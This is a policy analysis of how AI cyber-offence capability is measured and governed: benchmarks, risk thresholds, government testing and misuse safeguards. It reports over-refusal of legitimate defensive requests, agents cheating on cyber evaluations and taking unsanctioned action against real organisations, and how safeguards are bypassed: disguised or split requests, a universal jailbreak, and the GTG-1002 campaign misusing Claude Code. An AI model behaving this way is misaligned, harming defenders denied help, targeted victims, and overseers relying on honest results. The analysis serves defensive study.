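A model's overall capability level can be a poor guide to its hacking ability. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, a test of attacks on company networks. A government worried about such attacks would want the second result, which an average across science, software and mathematics would not show.

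The institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 used both The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks gives the model a known vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the vulnerability into a working exploit. It can earn partial credit for crashing the program, then for reading and writing memory it shouldn't have access to, then for taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

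Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 on average. An attacker needs that last stage to take over someone's browser, so the 32% score overstates how useful Kimi K3 would have been. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws, since the model is given them at the start.

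CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into a single cyber score. On its scale, a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. Other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes therefore give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the possibility that the model is unusually good or bad at skills they didn't test.

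The comparison also doesn't measure how useful each model would be to an ordinary criminal. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Switching off safeguards is the right way to compare capability, but an ordinary criminal can't do it so easily. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to that criminal than a stronger American model that refuses to help, even though its capability was "significantly below" the frontier.

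CAISI and UK AISI did not publish costs for Kimi K3, but UK AISI published costs for other models in July. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. The gap was larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although UK AISI ran the open models through other providers.

The same comparison is less meaningful on The Last Ones. A full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But the extra runs wouldn't help if the model stalls at the same step every time.

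*Beyond Success Rate* objects to evaluations that measure peak capability without limiting cost, and cites UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview as an example. It accepts that such tests reflect what attackers could do, but argues that a security team choosing a tool needs to know what it can do at a price the team can afford. The objection is stronger for defenders, who pay for monitoring every day, than for attackers, who might be willing to spend a few hundred dollars on one valuable target.

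### How the results compare with NIST's draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its draft mainly for developers, but it also directs outside evaluators to the draft's provisions on documentation. The two institutes publish much of what those provisions call for, with some gaps:

| Subject | UK AISI's cyber tests | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Gives token limits and describes the scaffold as simple; did little tuning for open models | Gives the token limit for The Last Ones; ran only selected tests |
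| Human baselines | Timed experts on just over a third of the shorter tasks; estimated the rest | Estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones; gives no human times for ExploitBench |
| Cost | Gives prices per task or per run for several models | Gives none |
| Contamination | Uses private tasks; also reports cheating by models | Uses public and private tests; reports no check for memorised answers |
| Threat profile | Describes the kind of network a model could attack | Describes the same kind of network |

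Elicitation and cost are the easiest of these for an outsider to judge, because anyone who knows the token limit and the price can work out whether a criminal could afford to do more. UK AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, making them look further behind than they are, because it did not try to improve their performance.

It is harder to judge contamination, meaning whether a model saw a test's solutions in training. ExploitBench uses vulnerabilities from after 2023, but a 2026 model could still have seen solutions to them. Private ranges avoid the problem of published answers, and Zero Energy had no planned solution that could leak and no internet connection. Agents can still cheat in other ways, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test took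 sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The weakest part of UK AISI's testing is its connection to a threat profile. UK AISI describes the network a model could attack, but not which group would use the model or what that group can already do. Readers can infer some of this. For example, a ransomware group that buys access to a hospital's network but lacks people who can navigate it would start roughly where The Last Ones starts, so the result is directly relevant to that group. Neither range closely matches the situation of a spy agency that has to stay hidden in a ministry's network for a year.

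The tests also don't measure how much a model adds to what the group could do without it. UK AISI did not test how much the Astra models would help a human attacker in Zero Energy, and it published no comparison with a skilled human team on the same network. A developer could use the results as strong evidence of what the models can do alone, but would still need its own estimate of the attacker's existing skills to work out the marginal risk.

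## At what level of capability must a developer act, and who decides?

UK AISI's results show that some models can take over a hardened simulated network for a few hundred dollars. A developer with such a model has to decide whether to release it, and on what terms. The NIST draft, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes a procedure for making this decision but leaves each developer to set its own thresholds. It does not specify a test score, time horizon or expected loss at which developers must add safeguards or hold a model back.

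### A procedure without a number

The institute wants developers to start planning before training. It asks them to match each dangerous ability they expect with mitigations, weigh the mitigations' costs and benefits, and consider the risk in light of their own tolerance, which may reflect legal obligations. It also asks them to write down why they think the mitigations will be adequate, and what they will do if later tests suggest they aren't.

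Once the model exists, the developer tests it, adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk, which is the misuse risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The estimate depends on the planned release as well as the model. A model that can move through a hospital's network carries less risk if only fifty security companies can use it than if the public can. If the developer can't manage the risk adequately, the institute asks it to consider changing or delaying the release. The developer could add safeguards, spend more time improving the estimate, or give fewer people access.

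An outsider would struggle to show that a developer had departed from these guidelines by releasing a model. The developer should record why it judged the risk to be within its tolerance, but it sets that tolerance itself and may change it. The institute gives an increase in expected benefits as one reason for a change. A more useful model may justify more risk, but a company keen to release a model could also cite higher expected benefits to defend accepting a risk it would have rejected a year earlier.

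The institute is firmer about theft. If a developer relies on keeping a model confidential and learns of a greater danger of unauthorised access, it should adjust or halt development until it has dealt with that danger. The developer still decides whether its response is sufficient.

### How large should the margin of safety be?

The institute suggests that developers leave a margin of safety in case the real risk is higher than they estimate. After release, attackers may find better ways to use the model or new ways around its safeguards. The institute recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but gives no formula.

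UK AISI estimated that a higher token limit raised the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards for any model with a 14-hour horizon in an attacker's hands, but tests with the lower limit. It would need those safeguards in place when the measured horizon reached about 2 hours, a seventh of the level it cares about. If the safeguards took three months to prepare and horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have to start preparing them when the measured horizon was about 1.3 hours (2 ÷ 2^(3/4.7)).

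This covers only the token budget and the preparation time. Better scaffolds and new jailbreaks would require an even larger margin. But with a large margin, the developer will sometimes restrict a model that would have been of little use to attackers, and defenders will lose the use of it.

### Firm thresholds or room for judgement

The July 2024 draft recommended that each developer define a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable. Several organisations objected in public comments, for different reasons.

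The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted much firmer limits. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) recommends numerical limits, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a release leads to more than 1,000 deaths. It also recommends "red lines", which are commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model passes specific capability tests. MIRI thought independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise these limits, and that ideally a qualified third party would set or approve them.

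A numerical limit is hard to apply. Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts were so far apart that the same model could pass or fail a 1-in-1,000 limit depending on which experts the developer asked. MIRI concedes that good methods for checking such limits don't yet exist, so for the most severe risks it wants an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

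Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, proposed a way around this problem in their *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (2024). They distinguish risk thresholds, which concern the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which pair a level of ability with the mitigations it requires. Risk thresholds are more principled, because harm is what ultimately matters, but capability thresholds are easier to check. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, rather than deciding on a release by comparing a risk estimate with a limit.

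A developer might first decide the largest increase in yearly ransomware losses it would accept, then ask experts what a model would have to do to cause that increase. If they settled on completing a cyber range like The Last Ones in half of all attempts, the developer could test for that. The threshold would still depend on the experts' guess, but the developer would have set it before having a finished model to sell. The main weakness is that a capability threshold can go out of date. If hospitals improved their defences, or a competitor released an equally capable model, the same test result would imply a different added risk.

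The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, argued for flexibility in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It said that measuring misuse risk was in its infancy and recommended labelling a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance exists for it. It warned against treating all models alike, since the developer of an open model has less control over how it is used. SIIA also feared that voluntary practices would become law, as NIST guidance already had in Colorado, and that people would take "managing" a risk to mean eliminating it.

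SIIA's members have an interest in lighter rules, but MIRI agrees with SIIA about the state of the science. SIIA sees the difficulty of measuring risks as a reason not to hold developers to demanding standards, whereas MIRI sees it as a reason for caution and thinks it may be inappropriate to release a powerful model widely at all. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but they would not settle who should bear the consequences of any remaining uncertainty.

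Like Schuett and colleagues' proposal, the January 2025 draft pairs capabilities with mitigations. But it doesn't require the developer to set the level of capability in advance, which is the part of the proposal that would have constrained later decisions.

### The EU Code's risk tiers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also lets developers choose the capability levels at which they must act, but those who sign it have to define some. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

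Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess. The category covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could enable such attacks by "significantly lowering barriers to entry" for attackers or by significantly increasing the impact of their operations. The first is what the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls accessibility, and the second covers both automation and attainment.

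For each risk, signatories define tiers based at least partly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories then explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for poor elicitation, later improvements and safeguard failures. If the risk is unacceptable under their own criteria, they have committed not to go ahead until it is acceptable. Under NIST's draft, they would only have to consider changing or delaying the release.

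Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Meta, for example, declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both have to meet the same duties for any model in this class.

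Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and if the developer refuses, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but signatories send it a report on each one.

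### State laws and the attacker at the keyboard

California and New York define the danger more narrowly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for identifying models that could cause a catastrophe. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack to qualify, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

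That last condition excludes much of what Appendix E means by cyber misuse. A criminal who has a model write an exploit and then uses it to break into a power company is supervising the attack, however much damage follows. The law probably does cover someone who gives an agent a target and leaves it to work, or an agent that attacks unprompted. It probably would not have covered the espionage campaign reported in November 2025, because people planned it and stepped in when necessary.

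New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, the version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered cyberattacks only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention. It would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act's definition of such harm into line with California's.

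| | Person attacking with a model's help | Attack without human oversight | Minimum scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft, Appendix E | Covered | Covered, if someone intended it | Potentially significant effects |
| EU Code, cyber offence | Covered | Covered, if an attacker uses the model this way | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
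| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Not covered | Covered | As in California |

The state definitions made more sense when a fully automated attack seemed to be the extreme case. They don't cover a skilled group that uses a model to find zero-days but directs the attack itself. The NCSC expected this use of models to be among the most important changes.

Both states let developers choose their own thresholds, but a published threshold has legal consequences. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes clear commitments more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

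### The levels that developers set for themselves

OpenAI defines its own capability levels in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

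OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the system card, the report published with the model, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards as a margin of safety.

In September 2026, about seven months later, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, the highest. It released Astra that month, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted to selected users. A capability threshold is meant to allow such a release if the safeguards are adequate. A red line in Schuett and colleagues' sense would have ruled it out whatever the safeguards.

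OpenAI's definitions are more specific than anything in NIST's draft, but they still need interpretation. In Zero Energy, UK AISI gave Astra only an objective, and Astra found its own way to achieve it, which resembles the second definition of Critical. But Zero Energy had no security team, so someone could reasonably dispute whether it counts as a hardened target. OpenAI writes the definitions, runs many of the tests and decides whether the results meet them.

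The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber level. A model reaches it if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to a risk threshold, so it is harder to test than OpenAI's levels but doesn't depend on one type of attack. The company also uses a lower "alert threshold" for advance warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold in 2025, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself.

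Anthropic took a looser approach to cyber. The 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating but set no formal threshold for stronger safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it weakened its general pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition leaves part of the decision to the least cautious competitor, because a company without such a lead can always point to a rival that would carry on.

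### Government tests before release

The US government can test some models before release, under agreements with their developers. CAISI signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

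According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where testers could presumably use knowledge of real attackers that a company doesn't have. NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a response to a bad result, so a developer that disagreed with CAISI could release the model unchanged.

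President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies rather than developers set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies have 60 days to set that level and to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

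Participation is voluntary, however. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to help secure critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this early release, not necessarily before the public one, and the order sets no minimum time between the two releases. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan would have allowed 90 days.

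The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance", so it can't be used to block a release after a poor test result. The lawyers writing for Mondaq nevertheless think participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

The order does not remove powers the government may have under other laws. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a case in which the administration considered a model unsafe to release. The commentary gives no details, so it is weak evidence that tests led to the controls. But export controls would allow the government to limit a release without a licensing scheme for AI.

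Outsiders can't tell how the new process works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document or the measures it would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two had reached in September.

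Keeping the test tasks secret is easy to defend, because if they were public, developers could train on them and attackers could learn what worries the NSA. A column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the tests' real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive abilities, not to certify models as safe. But the Homeland Security Newswire commentary points out that the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or whether passing is meaningful.

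CAISI's successor, CAISSI, has also become less open. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the link to the White House to bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

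UK AISI depends on developers' consent too. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two companies would not give UK AISI access to test new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. UK AISI's results for two Astra models show that OpenAI did not refuse it all access. But a developer that can choose which models to submit can avoid a poor result by not submitting a model.

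## Can safeguards stop attackers without blocking defenders?

OpenAI's framework and the EU Code both allow a developer to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. In cybersecurity, good safeguards have to stop attackers without blocking the people who defend networks, even though both groups ask models for much the same help.

In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes how attackers can disguise malicious requests. A criminal can present a phishing email as ordinary business outreach, or pose as a developer who wants to fix the flaws that the model finds. He can also ask separately for commands or pieces of code that do harm only when combined. The institute concludes that developers may be unable to prevent all of this without also blocking some legitimate work. It still thinks models should help less with openly malicious tasks, but recommends combining refusals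 with other measures.

### Refusals and classifiers judge one request

In refusal training, a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This requires no extra software, but the model can use only the conversation to judge whether a request is harmful. The institute calls such safeguards brittle because models often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it.

A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, or try to remove it after training, which is called "unlearning". The institute's examples of data to filter out are biological sequences and illegal sexual images. Hacking knowledge would be much harder to separate out, since a model that had never learned how SQL injection works would probably write code vulnerable to it.

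Classifiers are separate programs that score requests or answers for signs of misuse. If the score is above a chosen cut-off, the system blocks or changes the answer. A classifier that scores answers can catch some misuse that one scoring only requests would miss, such as when a vague question leads the model to write ransomware. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Lowering the cut-off catches more attackers but also blocks more defenders.

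Anthropic treats the clearest cases differently from the ambiguous ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how its most capable models now block prohibited activity, such as ransomware development or mass data theft, as soon as a user requests it. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, the company has a verification programme for defenders. This division seems sensible because many people have a good reason to test an exploit, but few have one to develop ransomware.

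### How often safeguards refuse the wrong people

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often AI models refused requests in 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 291 times (12.2%). The refusal rate was 19.5% for a model described as safety-focused, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open-source model.

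Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. The difference remained when users explained their defensive purpose or said they had authorisation. The study interprets this as a sign that models match keywords instead of judging intent.

Keywords can't explain all the refusals, though. If the two rates together cover all the conversations, only about 5% of requests, or about 125, can have contained the sensitive words, because a larger share would push the overall rate above 12.2%. About 38 of those requests were refused. The other 250 or so refusals were of requests without those words, so completely fixing the keyword problem would lower the overall rate only to about 11%.

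A model can also reasonably give little weight to a claim of authorisation, because attackers can make the same claim. The study shows that these models refused a lot of legitimate work, but it does not show that they could have accepted that work without helping more attackers. Researchers would need to give the same models malicious requests too, and compare how often they refuse legitimate requests with how often they accept malicious ones.

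The harm from a refusal depends on what the user does next. In RAND's uplift trial, many of the people the models refused asked again. A student in a contest has time to do that, but an analyst trying to contain a break-in may not, and an automated defence tool might stop working after a refusal.

### How much misuse gets through

UK AISI tested whether attackers could get past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had described these safeguards as its strongest yet and said it designed them to reduce misuse while preserving legitimate use. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. According to Digital Watch, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Decoder reports that the experts needed six hours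 to develop it.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the published result applies to an earlier version. It is still a poor result, because a state group or a skilled criminal gang can easily spare six hours of expert time. A novice would lack the expertise but could use a working method that somebody else shared.

The test measured whether experts could get prohibited answers. An attacker also has to keep using the model throughout the operation, which gives the developer more opportunities to notice the misuse.

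### Watching accounts over time

A developer that offers its model through an online service can require user accounts and look for patterns across many requests. The institute recommends doing this to identify and block attackers.

Some invented numbers show why it can help. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is three times as likely as a legitimate one to send a particular kind of suspicious request. After one such request, the probability that the user is malicious rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%. If each further request were independent evidence, the odds would triple every time:

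odds after n requests = (1 / 999) × 3^n

After five requests the probability would be about 20%, and after seven about 69%. A developer that judged each request separately would never estimate a probability above 0.3%.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may send suspicious requests all day. Once the developer knows that a user does this kind of work, it learns almost nothing from another request of the same type. It needs evidence that would distinguish a tester from a thief, such as whether the client has agreed to the test. The institute accepts that account monitoring can have the same difficulty as refusals in telling misuse from security research.

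Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' activity to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, with a correlation of only 0.27 between the two. The median account used 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A monitoring system that looked for users who tried many different techniques would have missed some of the worst attackers and flagged many minor ones.

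A better indicator of risk was whether people used the model inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the accounts used it to move from one machine to another, while 69% used it to develop tools such as malware before an attack. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This link may be partly built into the score, which includes how much the model contributed to the harm and the actual or potential impact.

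The score adds these elements and a measure of the threat the user poses, instead of multiplying them. Guru and colleagues preferred addition because they wanted to notice, for example, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a researcher with no bad intent could also get a fairly high score for building something dangerous.

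The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The data covers only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so readers can't tell from it how many attackers the company missed or how many legitimate users it wrongly flagged.

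Account monitoring also relies on the account's owner being the one using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use a model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic suspects that they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. In such a case, the attacker's requests are mixed with a real customer's, and checking that customer's identity when it opened the account would not have helped.

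### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are probably a small minority of a popular model's users, which makes even an accurate detector produce many false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are legitimate, and the detector flags 999 of them.

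That is about 11 false alarms for every true one. Only about 8% of the flagged users are malicious (90 out of 1,089), even though the detector is right about 99% of legitimate users. In general, if p is the share of users who are malicious, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate users it wrongly flags:

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

The result depends heavily on who the users are and how often the detector makes mistakes about them:

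| Malicious users | Legitimate users wrongly flagged | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 4.2 |

The last row could represent users who often ask about hacking. Most of the non-attackers in this group are security professionals whose work looks like an attack, so the detector makes far more mistakes, even though attackers are more common here, which should make detection easier. Defenders therefore receive a much larger share of the false alarms than the overall 1% suggests.

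### Machines first, then people

The institute suggests dealing with this in tiers, with cheap automated scans covering everything and people checking what the scans flag. Reviewers can consider context that a classifier lacks, and most customers keep their privacy because nobody reads their conversations.

Suppose reviewers check the 1,089 flagged users above, clear 95% of the legitimate ones and correctly identify 90% of the malicious ones. They would ban 81 attackers and about 50 legitimate users, so false alarms per attacker caught would fall from 11 to about 0.6. The service would also miss 19 of the 100 attackers instead of 10, because reviewers would wrongly clear nine. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 545 hours.

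Human review may also be too slow to stop an attack. In one break-in described by Anthropic, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If a reviewer looked at the case the next day, the attackers might already have the data. The AI developer could suspend flagged accounts until someone has reviewed them, but in the example that would cut off 999 legitimate users, some of whom might be responding to an attack. Limiting automatic suspension to the most dangerous activity, such as mass theft of data, would cut off fewer legitimate users.

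### Making the output less useful to attackers

Some safeguards don't require the developer to guess anyone's intent. The institute gives the example of a visible watermark on AI-generated video of a person. An honest film-maker can usually accept the watermark, but it makes the video useless to a fraudster who wants an employee to believe that her boss is calling.

Watermarks help with few cyber tasks. A label on an exploit doesn't stop it from working, and a plain-text phishing email can't carry a mark that the recipient would see and the sender couldn't delete. Watermarks are therefore mainly useful against deception with images, sound or video, and only if the attacker doesn't switch to a tool that omits them.

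### Testing safeguards against a determined opponent

The institute's Practice 4.2 asks developers to have a red team try to get past the safeguards before release. The developer gives the team a definite goal, a way to measure success and a reason to try hard. If attempting the real harm would be too dangerous, the team can attempt a substitute, which should be at least as easy as the real one. If the substitute were harder, the team might fail at it while a real attacker succeeded.

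The team needs relevant expertise and should be independent of the developer, with no incentive to fail. It should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker could find out. The developer then compares the team's skills, time and money with the attacker's. If the attacker has more, the developer can compensate, for example by splitting a complex task into parts or giving the team extra access to the model. The institute also suggests waiving any terms of service or legal claims that would hinder the team.

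Developers should consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. If the model can't do the task without safeguards, its failure in the finished product doesn't show that the safeguards work. The institute also wants developers to consider each level of access an attacker might have and find the lowest at which the team succeeds. Finally, they should consider what information about bypassing the safeguards may become public and how quickly they could respond.

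The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit, had asked for some of this in its comments on the July 2024 draft (CDT, 2024). It wanted red teams to include subject experts, learn the common ways of bypassing safeguards, and work in realistic settings. It also wanted developers to tell companies that build on their models how uncertain the test results are. A safeguard that works in a chatbot may not work in a coding agent that another company built on the same model.

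A red-team exercise gives one piece of evidence, and a developer still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough overall. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for this:

1. State the requirements. A usage policy might forbid customers to carry out cyber attacks. The developer turns this into a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing so with the model, and says which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
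2. List the safeguards. System safeguards prevent people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep both working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient. This can include red-team exercises, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attempts to defeat the safeguards. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
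4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks may defeat safeguards that worked at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why. UK AISI sees value in having outsiders review this justification and in publishing a version with sensitive parts removed.

For the hospital scenario, a developer might require that a moderately skilled criminal group can't use the model to extend its access across a network. The developer could list refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring as safeguards, then hire testers with similar skills to try to get past them. If the testers succeeded in six hours, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards and test again, or explain why the group couldn't do the same.

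UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later gave an example of the written argument that the last step calls for, in the form of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. The example should help developers, who could otherwise collect test results without explaining how the results support their conclusions.

Neither Practice 4.2 nor the five steps include a test of how much legitimate work the safeguards block, so a developer could do well on both by refusing nearly every question about security. The institute asks developers to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of mitigations when they plan them, but it doesn't tell them to measure how much legitimate work they block. Developers could do this without much extra work by adding authorised defensive requests, like those in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, to the test and reporting the share of these requests refused alongside the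 share of attacks missed. A buyer or regulator could then tell whether safeguards that block more attackers do so by distinguishing them better from defenders or just by refusing more requests.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The best-known case of safeguards failing and then partly working is the espionage campaign in which attackers automated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

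The attackers connected Claude Code to widely available open-source hacking tools. People chose the targets, and the system searched the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. It stopped for human approval at important points, such as before exploiting a flaw or copying data out. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each operation.

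In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a single flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore contributed about 3% to 5% of the time in these examples, less than the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them. The larger figure presumably includes work such as choosing targets and starting each campaign.

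Refusal training failed as Appendix E had warned it might. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Monitoring activity over time therefore caught an attack that judging single requests had missed, but only after it had begun.

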